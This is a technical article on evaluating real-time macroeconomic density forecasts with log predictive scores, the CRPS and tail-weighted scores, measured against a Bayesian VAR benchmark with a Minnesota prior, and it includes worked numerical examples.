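# Comparing density forecasts with log predictive scores against a Bayesian VAR benchmark in real time

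## What a real-time density forecast comparison is

A real-time density forecast comparison tests rival models for forecasting economic quantities such as output growth, inflation and interest rates. Each model produces a probability distribution for a future value, using only the data available on the forecast date. Once the statistical office publishes the value, the economist running the test takes the natural logarithm of the probability density each model assigned to it. A model's score is the average of these logarithms over many dates. Economists usually report scores relative to a fixed benchmark model, which in macroeconomics is very often a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), a set of equations that predict several economic series from their own and each other's recent values.

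### Density forecasts and their use at central banks

A forecast that GDP will grow by 3 per cent next year is a point forecast. Tay (2015), in *A brief survey of density forecasting in macroeconomics*, contrasts this with a forecast that growth will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The second is a density forecast, which Tay and Wallis (2000), in *Density Forecasting*, define as an estimate of the probability distribution of a variable's possible future values. Unlike the point forecast, it implies that growth has about a 68 per cent chance of being between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent and about a 2 per cent chance of being below 2 per cent.

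Growth can take any value on a continuous scale, so the probability of any one exact value is zero. A density forecast instead gives a curve whose height at each value is the density, and probabilities are areas under the curve. In Tay's example, the curve is about 0.80 high at 3 per cent, so a strip a tenth of a percentage point wide there holds roughly 8 per cent of the probability. At 2 per cent, the height is about 0.11.

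Central banks came to want density forecasts because a single projected path misled their readers. In *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), the Bank of England economists Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained why the Bank had dropped its older inflation chart. That chart showed one projected path inside a shaded band, whose edges lay one average past error above and below the path. Readers focused on small changes in the path and often took the edges of the band for the limits of what could happen, although the Bank expected inflation to fall outside the band nearly half the time. Since February 1996 the Bank had instead published a "fan chart", a probability distribution drawn in shaded bands that together cover 90 per cent of the probability. The distribution could also be skewed, which let the Bank express judgements that a single number cannot. For example, when several building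 societies became banks in 1997 and paid windfalls to their members, the Bank's central view was that households would spend little of the money in the first year, but it thought higher spending a much greater risk than lower.

The fan chart has since lost favour at the Bank. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, told the Bank in 2024 to scrap it because it had weak conceptual foundations and drew little public attention. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations. Bernanke was criticising a way of presenting a committee's judgement, so his review does not settle whether a statistical model can produce useful probabilities, which can be tested.

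The width of a forecast distribution is hard to get right, and mistakes in it don't show up in a record of point forecast errors. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, gives two examples from the United States. A forecaster in 2007 who assumed constant variances and used data from 1960 to 2006 would probably have issued a density for growth that was far too wide, because the 1970s were much more turbulent than the years since the mid-1980s. In late 2008, the same assumption applied to data from 1985 onwards would probably have given a density for 2009 that was too narrow.

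### A vector autoregression with two variables

A vector autoregression (VAR) regresses each variable on recent values of all the variables. With quarterly growth $g$, inflation $\pi$ and one lag, it has two equations:

$$g_t = c_1 + a_{11}\,g_{t-1} + a_{12}\,\pi_{t-1} + e_{1t}$$

$$\pi_t = c_2 + a_{21}\,g_{t-1} + a_{22}\,\pi_{t-1} + e_{2t}$$

The $c$'s and $a$'s are fixed numbers that the economist has to estimate. The $e$'s are shocks, the part of each quarter's figures that the economist could not have predicted from last quarter's figures. Suppose the growth equation has $c_1 = 1.5$, $a_{11} = 0.3$ and $a_{12} = -0.1$, and that last quarter growth was 2 per cent and inflation 3 per cent. The central forecast for growth is then 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.8 per cent.

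Six coefficients are easy to estimate, but useful systems have many more. Litterman's *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (1986) describes a system with seven variables and six lags, which has 43 coefficients per equation and 301 in all, to be estimated from 127 quarters of data. With that many coefficients, ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a regression, fits noise in the sample, which makes the forecasts worse.

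The Bayesian remedy is to begin with a prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients that the economist chooses before looking at the data. The usual choice for a BVAR, the Minnesota prior, starts from the idea that each series mostly follows its own recent past. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the updated distribution of the coefficients. When data are scarce, the posterior stays close to the prior, and as data accumulate, the prior has less influence.

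The step from coefficients to a forecast goes through the predictive density. If $\theta$ stands for all the unknown parameters and $y_{1:T}$ for the data up to date $T$, it is

$$p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+1}\mid \theta,\, y_{1:T})\; p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})\; d\theta .$$

In words: work out the forecast distribution for each possible set of parameters, then average these distributions, with the posterior as the weights.

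That average accounts for uncertainty about both next quarter's shock and the coefficients. The shock would be unknown even if we knew every coefficient exactly. Uncertainty about the coefficients matters because if $a_{11}$ were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the central forecast above would be 2.0 instead of 1.8. If the shock to growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and the central forecast has a posterior standard deviation of 0.6, the variances add to 4 + 0.36 = 4.36, so the predictive density has a standard deviation of about 2.09. More data would shrink the 0.6 but not the 2, which measures the variability of the shocks themselves.

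Economists usually simulate density forecasts. Clark draws a set of parameters from the posterior, draws future shocks, computes the resulting forecast, and repeats this 10,000 times. Some methods skip part of this. Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo review one that assumes a distribution for the errors and ignores parameter uncertainty. Ignoring it would make little difference in the example above, but it could matter a good deal with 301 coefficients and a short sample.

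### Why a benchmark, and why a BVAR

A score on its own is hard to interpret because it depends on how calm the period was. Comparing it with a benchmark's score over the same period removes most of that effect. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) applies this reasoning, although only to point forecasts. The typical error of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts (the root mean squared error) rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. Over the whole decade, however, a BVAR and a simple autoregression, which forecasts a variable from its own past only, would have had errors 10 to 20 per cent larger than the Bank's. Bank staff therefore attribute much of the deterioration to a more volatile economy.

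The first benchmarks were simpler than a BVAR. According to Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, early studies commonly compared VARs with a random walk, which forecasts no change, and later studies used autoregressions because they were more accurate than the random walk for many variables.

Litterman's paper contains most of the reasons the BVAR became a benchmark. Commercial forecasters at the time adjusted their models' output by hand and never published the unadjusted figures, so outsiders could not tell the model's skill from the forecaster's. A BVAR needed no such adjustment, anyone could reproduce it, and it ran on a personal computer in about three minutes. It also produced a complete probability distribution automatically.

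The BVAR also had a respectable but uneven forecasting record. Litterman had published forecasts from a six-variable BVAR every month since May 1980, and after five years he compared them with those of three commercial services. Four quarters ahead, the BVAR's typical error for real GNP was 1.83 per cent, against 2.47 for the best of the three. For the price level, the BVAR's error was 2.97 per cent, against 1.33 for the best service. Litterman warned that the sample was small and the errors correlated. The comparison covered only point forecasts, so it made the BVAR a credible benchmark but did not show that its densities were good.

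By 2013 Clark and McCracken judged that Bayesian estimation had probably become more common than least squares in the VAR forecasting literature. One key reason was that BVARs often forecast better, by a margin that grows with the size of the system, but they also cited a case where least squares did better. BVARs are still used in recent comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares a benchmark BVAR with constant parameters against one whose parameters and shock variances drift over time, though it does not use log scores. *MACROCAST* (2026), a paper about a machine-learning model for real-time forecasting, includes a BVAR among its econometric models.

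### The exercise as a loop

The forecast origin is the date on which an economist makes a forecast or simulates making one. A vintage is the data set as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. A real-time exercise uses only the vintage available at each origin, whereas a pseudo out-of-sample exercise truncates a single revised data set at successive dates. Using truncated revised data can change how the models rank. In *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, Pfarrhofer (2020) found that the euro-area model with the best one-month-ahead score on truncated revised data came second to last on real-time data.

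The steps below follow Clark's study of four US variables, where the first forecast origin is the first quarter of 1985. Each step involves at least one choice that can change the result.

1. Take the vintage at the origin. Clark's vintage for 1985:Q1 shows the data as they stood around the middle of that quarter, with output and prices running only to the end of 1984. The timing of the vintage within the quarter matters, as does the way the economist fills in series whose latest figures are not yet out.
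2. Estimate every model, the benchmark included, on that vintage. The sample may go back as far as the data allow or cover only a recent window; Clark tries both, with a fixed start in 1961 and with a moving window of 80 quarters. Priors enter here too, as does the decision to hold the shocks' variances constant or let them change.
3. Form each model's one-step density, the predictive density for the first quarter that the vintage lacks. For Clark that is 1985:Q1 itself, so "one quarter ahead" means the quarter already under way. The density may or may not allow for parameter uncertainty.
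4. Wait for the outcome. Statistical offices publish GDP for the same quarter several times over, and Clements (2022), in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models*, mentions advance estimates, first-final figures and the latest available vintage as common choices. Clark uses the second available figure, which for 1985:Q1 is normally in the 1985:Q3 vintage, while the Bank of England prefers figures three years old.
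5. Take the natural log of each model's density at the outcome. A simulation yields a cloud of values and no ready-made curve, so the answer depends on how the economist gets a height from it. Clark uses a formula for the normal distribution, for ease of computation. The density may also cover one variable or several jointly. In *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026), the guide to a software package, both versions are possible.
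6. Move to the next origin and repeat. Clark's one-quarter-ahead exercise makes 95 passes and ends in 2008:Q3. Start and end dates can decide a close contest, and so can the treatment of extreme quarters. The Bank of England generally leaves 2020:Q1 to 2022:Q2 out of its accuracy measures for GDP, but puts the Covid period back in when it compares itself with the benchmarks.
7. Average each model's logs over the origins. A plain average gives every quarter equal weight and hides when a model gained or lost its ground, which is why Pfarrhofer follows the running total month by month.
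8. Subtract the benchmark's average. The difference depends on which BVAR the economist chose, with which variables and what prior, and a small one may be luck.

The loop removes hindsight from the data but not from the models, since an economist who designs a model in 2009 already knows what happened in 1985. Litterman recognized this problem early. Adding the value of the dollar and a measure of stock prices to his BVAR cut its one-year-ahead error for the price level by 32 per cent in a test on past data. But he declined to enter the improved model in the contest with the commercial forecasters, because they had forecast those years without knowing how they would turn out.

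A made-up example with two origins shows the arithmetic of steps 5 to 8.

| Origin | Rival's density at the outcome | Benchmark's density at the outcome | Rival's log | Benchmark's log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.20 | −1.386 | −1.609 | +0.223 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.10 | −2.996 | −2.303 | −0.693 |
| Average | | | −2.191 | −1.956 | −0.235 |

The rival model beats the benchmark in the first quarter but loses the overall comparison, because its log score falls further below the benchmark's in the second quarter than it rises above it in the first.

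Throughout, the score is the log density itself, so a higher score is better and a positive difference favours the rival over the benchmark. Scores are often negative, in which case the one closer to zero is better. Some studies use the opposite sign. Clark, for example, uses a formula in which lower is better and reports average scores one quarter ahead, for all four variables jointly, of 8.600 for a BVAR estimated on the moving window and 9.228 for a set of autoregressions. With the sign reversed, these become −8.600 and −9.228, so the BVAR is ahead. The formula may also scale the log, so the order carries over more safely than the size of the gap. At the same horizon, the BVAR's point forecasts had typical errors 5 to 15 per cent larger than the autoregressions' for each of the four variables.

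## The log predictive score and what it rewards

If $f$ is the density that a model issued and $y$ is the outcome, the log predictive score is

$$S(f,y)=\ln f(y).$$

The same definition covers several variables at once. Then $y$ is the list of outcomes for the quarter and $f$ is their joint density, so the score is still one number per forecast date. For a forecast several quarters ahead, $f$ is the density the model issued that many quarters earlier.

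The height of a density depends on the unit of measurement. Recording growth as a fraction (0.02) instead of in percentage points (2) makes the density a hundred times as high and raises every score by ln 100, or about 4.6. Scores can therefore be positive, and the level of a single score means little, but the difference between two models' scores does not change with the unit.

### The normal case, term by term

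For a normal density with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score has three terms:

$$\ln f(y)=-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)\;-\;\ln\sigma\;-\;\tfrac12\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

The log score of a normal density forecast is the sum of three terms. The first is a constant, about −0.92. The second is a penalty for width, and doubling the standard deviation $\sigma$ lowers the score by 0.69 whatever the outcome. The third is a penalty for the squared standardised error, where the standardised error is the forecast error divided by $\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts this penalty to a quarter. Over many forecasts with the same $\sigma$, the average score is highest when $\sigma$ equals the root mean squared error of the central forecasts.

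Suppose model A's density for growth is N(2, 1) and benchmark B's is N(2, 4), where the second number is the variance. Both centre on 2 per cent, but B's standard deviation is twice A's.

| Outcome | Density | Constant | Width | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | A | −0.92 | 0 | −0.13 | −1.04 |
| 2.5 | B | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.03 | −1.64 |
| 6 | A | −0.92 | 0 | −8.00 | −8.92 |
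| 6 | B | −0.92 | −0.69 | −2.00 | −3.61 |

In an ordinary quarter, with growth of 2.5 per cent, A's log score is 0.60 higher than B's. In a quarter with growth of 6 per cent it is 5.31 lower, which cancels about nine ordinary gains. A's gain is at most 0.69, when growth is exactly 2 per cent. It falls to zero when growth is 1.36 percentage points from 2, and beyond that A's loss grows with the square of the miss. If growth were 10 per cent, A's score would be 23.3 lower than B's, cancelling about 39 ordinary gains.

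For a vector of $n$ variables with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the terms have the same roles:

$$\ln f(y)=-\tfrac n2\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac12\ln|\Sigma|-\tfrac12\,(y-\mu)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The determinant $|\Sigma|$ measures the joint spread, and the last term measures how unusual the combination of errors is. Take a model whose errors for inflation and the interest rate both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If both variables are one point above forecast, the joint score is −1.88. If inflation is one point above and the interest rate one point below, it is −6.33. Scoring each variable separately and adding the results gives −2.84 in both cases, so only the joint score depends on whether the model correctly predicts which errors occur together. Gustafsson and Villani (2026) note in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*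 that the typical squared distance in the last term also grows in proportion to the number of variables. Economists can therefore compare models of different sizes only on the variables that all of them forecast.

### Why the true density wins on average

A forecaster trying to maximise a score might do best by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters cannot raise their expected score by issuing a density other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if issuing any other density lowers it. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a standard way to assess probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

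The log score is strictly proper, and the proof needs only the fact that $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, apply it to the ratio of the issued density $f$ to the true density $p$:

$$E_p\!\left[\ln\frac{f(Y)}{p(Y)}\right]\;\le\;E_p\!\left[\frac{f(Y)}{p(Y)}\right]-1\;=\;\int p(y)\,\frac{f(y)}{p(y)}\,dy-1\;\le\;0 .$$

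The final step holds because the area under $f$ cannot exceed one. Equality throughout requires $f$ to equal $p$ wherever outcomes can fall. The expected loss from issuing $f$ instead of $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,f)=\int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{f(y)}\,dy .$$

If growth follows A's density, an economist who issues B's wider one lowers their log score by an average of 0.32 per quarter. If growth follows B's density, issuing A's lowers the score by an average of 0.81. Overconfidence is therefore penalized more heavily here, even though the standard deviation is wrong by a factor of two in both cases.

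The true density is unknown, so we can't compute either model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. But the term that depends only on the true density cancels in the difference between the two models' expected scores. As Diks and colleagues explain, the average score difference therefore estimates how much closer one model's density is to the true density than the other's, as measured by that divergence.

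If the score were the height of the density itself, without the logarithm, forecasters could expect to score better by reporting a density they don't believe. A forecaster who believes the outcome is standard normal would expect a score of 0.28 from reporting that density, but 0.38 from reporting a uniform density from -0.5 to 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery tried this rule on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each a normal density around the mean of five weather simulations. Typical errors were about 1.55 times the spread of the simulations, but the average score was best when the standard deviation was only 0.05 times the spread.

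Strict propriety also depends on computing the score from the whole density. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, describe the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which applies the normal formula to the mean and variance of any density. It is proper but not strictly proper, because two densities with the same mean and variance get the same score even if only one has a long lower tail. Clark's use of the normal formula for simulated densities has the same limitation.

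A model can also outscore the benchmark with a poor density if the benchmark's density is worse. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, therefore used a second check on five models of daily US stock returns. For each outcome, they calculated the probability the model had assigned to lower values. If a model's densities are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each method revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other did not.

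### From one-step scores to the marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians usually compare models by the marginal likelihood, the density that a model and its prior together give to the whole observed data set, with the parameters averaged out. It looks like a measure of how well a model fits the past, but it is also a forecasting record. With two observations, Bayes' rule gives the posterior after the first, and so the density for the second:

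$$p(y_2\mid y_1)=\int p(y_2\mid\theta,y_1)\,\frac{p(y_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y_1)}\,d\theta=\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)} .$$

Multiplying both sides by $p(y_1)$ and repeating the step for each later observation gives a product of one-step densities, and taking logs turns it into a sum:

$$\ln p(y_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1}),$$

where the term for $t=1$ is simply $\ln p(y_1)$, the density under the prior alone. Gneiting and Raftery credit this predictive reading to the statistician Philip Dawid. For two models A and B, subtracting one sum from the other gives

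$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln p_A(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})-\ln p_B(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})\big]=\ln\frac{p_A(y_{1:T})}{p_B(y_{1:T})},$$

which is the log of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. The Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the odds on A against B.

If the two growth densities are complete models with no parameters to estimate, A's total lead in log score after nine quarters of 2.5 per cent growth and one of 6 per cent is 0.09. This is a Bayes factor of 1.09, so the data barely change the odds. The 6 per cent quarter alone divided the odds on A by about 200. Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, recommends examining the log score terms one by one because they show which observations decided the result.

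The sum also penalizes complexity. A model with many coefficients to learn makes poor or vague forecasts early on, and those early terms stay in its total. Dawid also showed that in large samples the sum behaves like the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters minus $\tfrac12\ln T$ for each parameter. With the 127 quarters of Litterman's seven-variable system, the penalty is about 2.4 per coefficient. A tight prior reduces it because the model has less to learn from the data, which helps explain why a BVAR with 301 coefficients can still be a hard benchmark to beat.

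The identity is exact only if the score is the joint one-step-ahead score for all the modelled variables, parameter uncertainty is included, the estimation sample grows from a fixed start, and the data set stays the same throughout. The last condition fails when each forecast origin has its own data vintage. Economists sometimes use the Bayes factor scale outside these conditions. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025), a comparison of exchange-rate models, sums log scores for forecasts several periods ahead and treats a lead of more than 3 over the benchmark as strong preference. For one-step scores, a lead of 3 is a Bayes factor of about 20. At longer horizons the sum is no longer a log marginal likelihood, so the scale is only an analogy.

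### Why the first observations do not count

The first few terms of the sum depend heavily on the prior. Suppose that a series has an unknown mean and a known variance of 1, and that two economists agree on everything except the prior for the mean. Both centre it on zero, but one sets its variance to 100 and the other to 10,000. Both priors are nearly uninformative. If the first observation is 1, its log score is −3.23 under the tighter prior and −5.52 under the looser one. The gap of 2.3 amounts to a Bayes factor of about ten in favour of the tighter prior. After that one observation, the two posteriors for the mean have variances of 0.990 and 0.9999, so the two economists' later forecasts are nearly identical and the gap remains in the total however long the series runs.

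Geweke describes the extreme case, known as Lindley's paradox. As a model's prior becomes infinitely spread out, its marginal likelihood falls to zero, and the comparison favours any model with a fixed, proper prior regardless of the data. Very loose priors are often harmless for estimating coefficients, but they distort comparisons of full marginal likelihoods, and nobody can think carefully about the prior for each of hundreds of coefficients.

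The usual solution is to treat the first $t_0$ observations as training data. They update the prior, and scoring starts with the next one:

$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\ln p(y_{1:T})-\ln p(y_{1:t_0}).$$

In effect, the posterior after $t_0$ observations becomes the prior for the rest. Gustafsson and Villani give this as the reason that the log score depends less on the prior than the marginal likelihood does. (They also recommend the right-hand side as a way of computing the score, because the usual simulation method can be badly off at outliers.)

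Another of Geweke's reasons for dropping part of the sample was that economists design their models with hindsight. He concluded that economists can judge a model fairly only on observations from after it was built. Few can wait that long, so they use a training sample, which deals with the influence of the prior but leaves most of the hindsight in place.

There is no agreed length for the training sample. Gustafsson and Villani mention recent work by Siddhartha Chib that uses 15 per cent of the data. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) uses a century of US data, from 1875 to 1974, as its training sample and scores about half a century of forecasts. A longer training sample makes the prior matter less but leaves fewer outcomes to score, so one bad quarter weighs more.

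### The dispute over near misses

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. Suppose inflation turns out to be 2.5 per cent. Two forecasters had each spread 10 per cent of the probability evenly between 2 and 3, but the first put the remaining 90 per cent between 3 and 4 and the second put it between 9 and 10. Both densities equal 0.1 at 2.5, so both forecasters score −2.30, although the first expected inflation close to the outcome and the second expected very high inflation.

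The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability of an outcome at or below $z$. With the sign chosen so that higher is better,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. At every threshold $z$, the formula takes the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, and the integral adds up the gaps. The first of the two inflation forecasters scores −0.70 and the second −5.56.

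The CRPS is also strictly proper, for distributions with a finite mean. For a normal density, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form, with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and with $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal density and cumulative probability:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}-2\phi(z)-z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)\right].$$

For the two growth densities it yields the following.

| Outcome | A, N(2, 1) | B, N(2, 4) | A's lead, CRPS | A's lead, log score |
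|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.33 | −0.52 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| 6 | −3.44 | −2.91 | −0.53 | −5.31 |
| 10 | −7.44 | −6.87 | −0.56 | −23.31 |

Under the CRPS, the miss at 6 cancels about three ordinary gains instead of nine. A larger miss would hardly change the comparison, because A's loss relative to B can never exceed 0.56.

The statistician José Bernardo argued for locality in 1979, saying that only the probability a scientist attached to the immediate neighbourhood of the true value should count. He also proved that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local rule is the log score multiplied by a constant, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. Anyone who accepts locality and propriety is therefore left with the log score. Its one-step values also add up to a log marginal likelihood. Its heavy penalty for giving a low probability to what then happens can be justified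 too. Model A put the chance of growth of 6 per cent or more at about 1 in 32,000, and B put it at 1 in 44. Such a quarter would be strong evidence against A, and an economist who cares about rare events may want a score that reflects it.

Gneiting and Raftery thought Bernardo's principle was debatable, and noted that atmospheric scientists had argued for rules that take distance into account. Their own example of when distance matters is a density with several peaks. The CRPS is also in the units of the variable. For a point forecast, it reduces to the negative of the absolute error, so economists can compare point forecasts and densities on one scale.

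Their other objection is that forecasters can game the log score. In a 2005 forecasting contest in Southampton, the outcomes could take only certain discrete values, and the log score encouraged forecasters to put narrow spikes of density on exactly those values. Statistical offices publish inflation to one decimal place, so economists could in principle do the same, although the smooth densities from a BVAR don't have such spikes. The CRPS doesn't create this incentive because it uses cumulative probabilities.

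Recent VAR papers have tended to cite two practical advantages of the CRPS: it credits forecasts close to the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers than the log score. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, use it as their only score for whole densities for these reasons. Ferreira and colleagues cite the same advantages but report both scores. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* also reports both.

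The log score and the CRPS can rank forecasts differently because propriety guarantees only that the true density gets the best expected score. When all the densities are wrong, as is usual in economics, the two rules weigh their faults differently. In the air-pressure forecasts, the log score was best when the standard deviation was 2.41 times the spread of the simulations, and the CRPS was best at 1.62 times. Krüger and colleagues call the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance "ultimately subjective". In a comparison with a BVAR, the practical question is how much a few extreme quarters should count, and those quarters are the first to check when the two scores rank the models differently.

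### Scoring only the part that matters

Sometimes the user of a forecast cares about one region of the distribution. *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) gives the example of the Bank of England. The Bank's inflation target is 2 per cent, and it must write an open letter to the Chancellor if inflation goes below 1 or above 3 per cent. An economist studying large misses of the target would want to know which model is best outside that range.

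Amisano and Giacomini proposed in 2007 to multiply each log score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, for example 1 for outcomes below a threshold $r$ and 0 otherwise. This weighting makes the score improper. The expected weighted score is $\int w(y)\,p(y)\ln f(y)\,dy$, which is a constant times the expected ordinary log score if the true density were $w(y)\,p(y)$, rescaled to integrate to one. By the earlier proof, this rescaled density, not $p$, gets the best expected score. With a threshold weight, a forecaster does best by putting all the probability below the threshold.

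Suppose growth follows A's density, N(2, 1), and the economist gives weight only to quarters of negative growth. Every negative outcome is more than 2 points from the centre, where B's density is higher than A's, so the weighted score can never favour A, even though A is exactly right. Diks and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a standard normal and a fat-tailed Student-t density. They drew 10,000 series of 2,000 observations from the normal and gave weight only to outcomes below −2.5. The average weighted score favoured the wrong, fat-tailed density in almost every series.

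Their solution is to score a genuine likelihood, one that accounts for the probability on both sides of the threshold. The conditional likelihood score divides the density by the probability that the model gave to the region, $F(r)$:

$$S_{cl}(f,y)=\mathbf 1\{y\le r\}\,\ln\frac{f(y)}{F(r)} .$$

This removes the reward for moving probability into the tail, and leaves a score for the tail's shape. But it also discards the model's probability of landing in the tail at all, and for anyone worried about recessions that is half the question. The censored likelihood score brings it back:

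$$S_{csl}(f,y)=\mathbf 1\{y\le r\}\,\ln f(y)+\mathbf 1\{y>r\}\,\ln\big(1-F(r)\big).$$

When the outcome is above the threshold, the model's score is the log of the total probability it gave to outcomes above the threshold, so the shape of its density there has no effect. The table shows A's expected lead in score over B per quarter when A is the true density and the region of interest is growth below zero.

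| Score | A's expected lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary log score | +0.318 |
| Weighted log score | −0.033 |
| Conditional likelihood score | +0.011 |
| Censored likelihood score | +0.113 |

The conditional score correctly ranks A above B, but only by a small margin because it uses only the 2.3 per cent of quarters with negative growth. The censored score also uses the other quarters, for which A gave a 98 per cent probability of avoiding negative growth and B gave 84 per cent. In the simulations by Diks and colleagues, the censored score was also better than the conditional score at identifying the fat-tailed density as the worse forecast.

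Holzmann and Klar generalise the repair to any proper score. They multiply the density by the weight, rescale the result to an area of one, and apply the score to it, again weighted by $w(y)$. The result is a proper score for the shape of the density within the region, but it ignores the region's probability, so they add a proper score for that. If both are log scores, the first is the conditional score and their sum is the censored score, each up to a term that does not depend on the forecast.

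They also show that a regional score can separate two forecasts when the ordinary log score cannot. Their data come from a standard normal distribution. One forecast is correct above zero but too fat-tailed below it, and the other is correct below zero but too fat-tailed above it. With 100 observations and a region that starts near or above zero, a test with the censored score picks the right forecast about 60 per cent of the time.

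The CRPS is easier to weight than the log score. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011 to put the weight inside the integral, so that some thresholds count more than others. The squared gap at each threshold is a proper score, and the weights don't depend on the outcome, so the weighted score is also proper.

Weighted log scores are still used. Ferreira and colleagues, whose BVAR lets the volatility and skewness of shocks change over time and affect the economy, cite Amisano and Giacomini for a log score that emphasises both tails. On this score, their model's cumulative lead for US output over 1975 to 2023 is 1,085 against a restricted version in which volatility and skewness have no effect on the economy. The quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021 contribute 1,108, so the model is slightly behind outside the Covid period. It trails a model without skewness by 4,577, and all but 47 of that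 comes from the Covid quarters. Because the weighting is improper, we cannot tell from these scores alone whether a lead comes from better tails or only fatter ones. On the tail-weighted CRPS, the model is about 4 per cent worse than the restricted version in the Covid quarters and 1 per cent worse over the whole period.

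## The Bayesian VAR benchmark with a Minnesota prior

A weak benchmark makes every model compared with it look better. Two papers can both report a BVAR with a Minnesota prior as their benchmark and still use quite different models.

### Counting the coefficients

A VAR with $n$ variables and $p$ lags, or VAR($p$), is

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\Sigma).$$

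Here $y_t$ is the vector of the $n$ variables, $c$ is the vector of $n$ intercepts, each $A_k$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of coefficients on lag $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the shocks. Each equation has $1+np$ coefficients, so the system has $n(1+np)$. Kastner and Huber (2018) point out in *Sparse Bayesian Vector Autoregressions in Huge Dimensions* that this total grows with the square of the number of variables, while macroeconomic series stay short.

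*Bayesian VARs* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2012) forecasts 18 monthly US series with 13 lags, so each equation has 235 coefficients and the system has 4,230. The first estimation sample covers 143 months, from February 1974 to December 1985. Least squares has no unique solution on this sample because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit all 143 months exactly, and they give different forecasts for the next month.

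Least squares can estimate Litterman's seven-variable system, which has 43 coefficients per equation and 127 quarters of data, but the estimates forecast badly. Suppose the shocks have a variance of 1 and, for simplicity, that the regressors behave like independent normal draws. The mean squared residual is then only 84/127, or 0.66, because the 43 coefficients fit some of the noise. Errors in the coefficients raise the variance of next quarter's forecast error to about 1.52. A normal density with the variance of the residuals would score −1.86 on average, against −1.42 if the coefficients were known. Widening the density to the correct variance would raise the score to −1.63. The remaining loss comes from errors in the coefficients, which the prior is meant to reduce.

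### Means and standard deviations

Let $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ be the coefficient on lag $k$ of variable $j$ in the equation for variable $i$. The Minnesota prior gives each coefficient a normal distribution with

$$E\big[a^{(k)}_{ij}\big]=\begin{cases}\delta_i & \text{if } j=i,\ k=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad
\mathrm{sd}\big[a^{(k)}_{ij}\big]=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\lambda_1}{k} & \text{if } j=i\\[2mm] \dfrac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{k}\,\dfrac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j} & \text{if } j\neq i.\end{cases}$$

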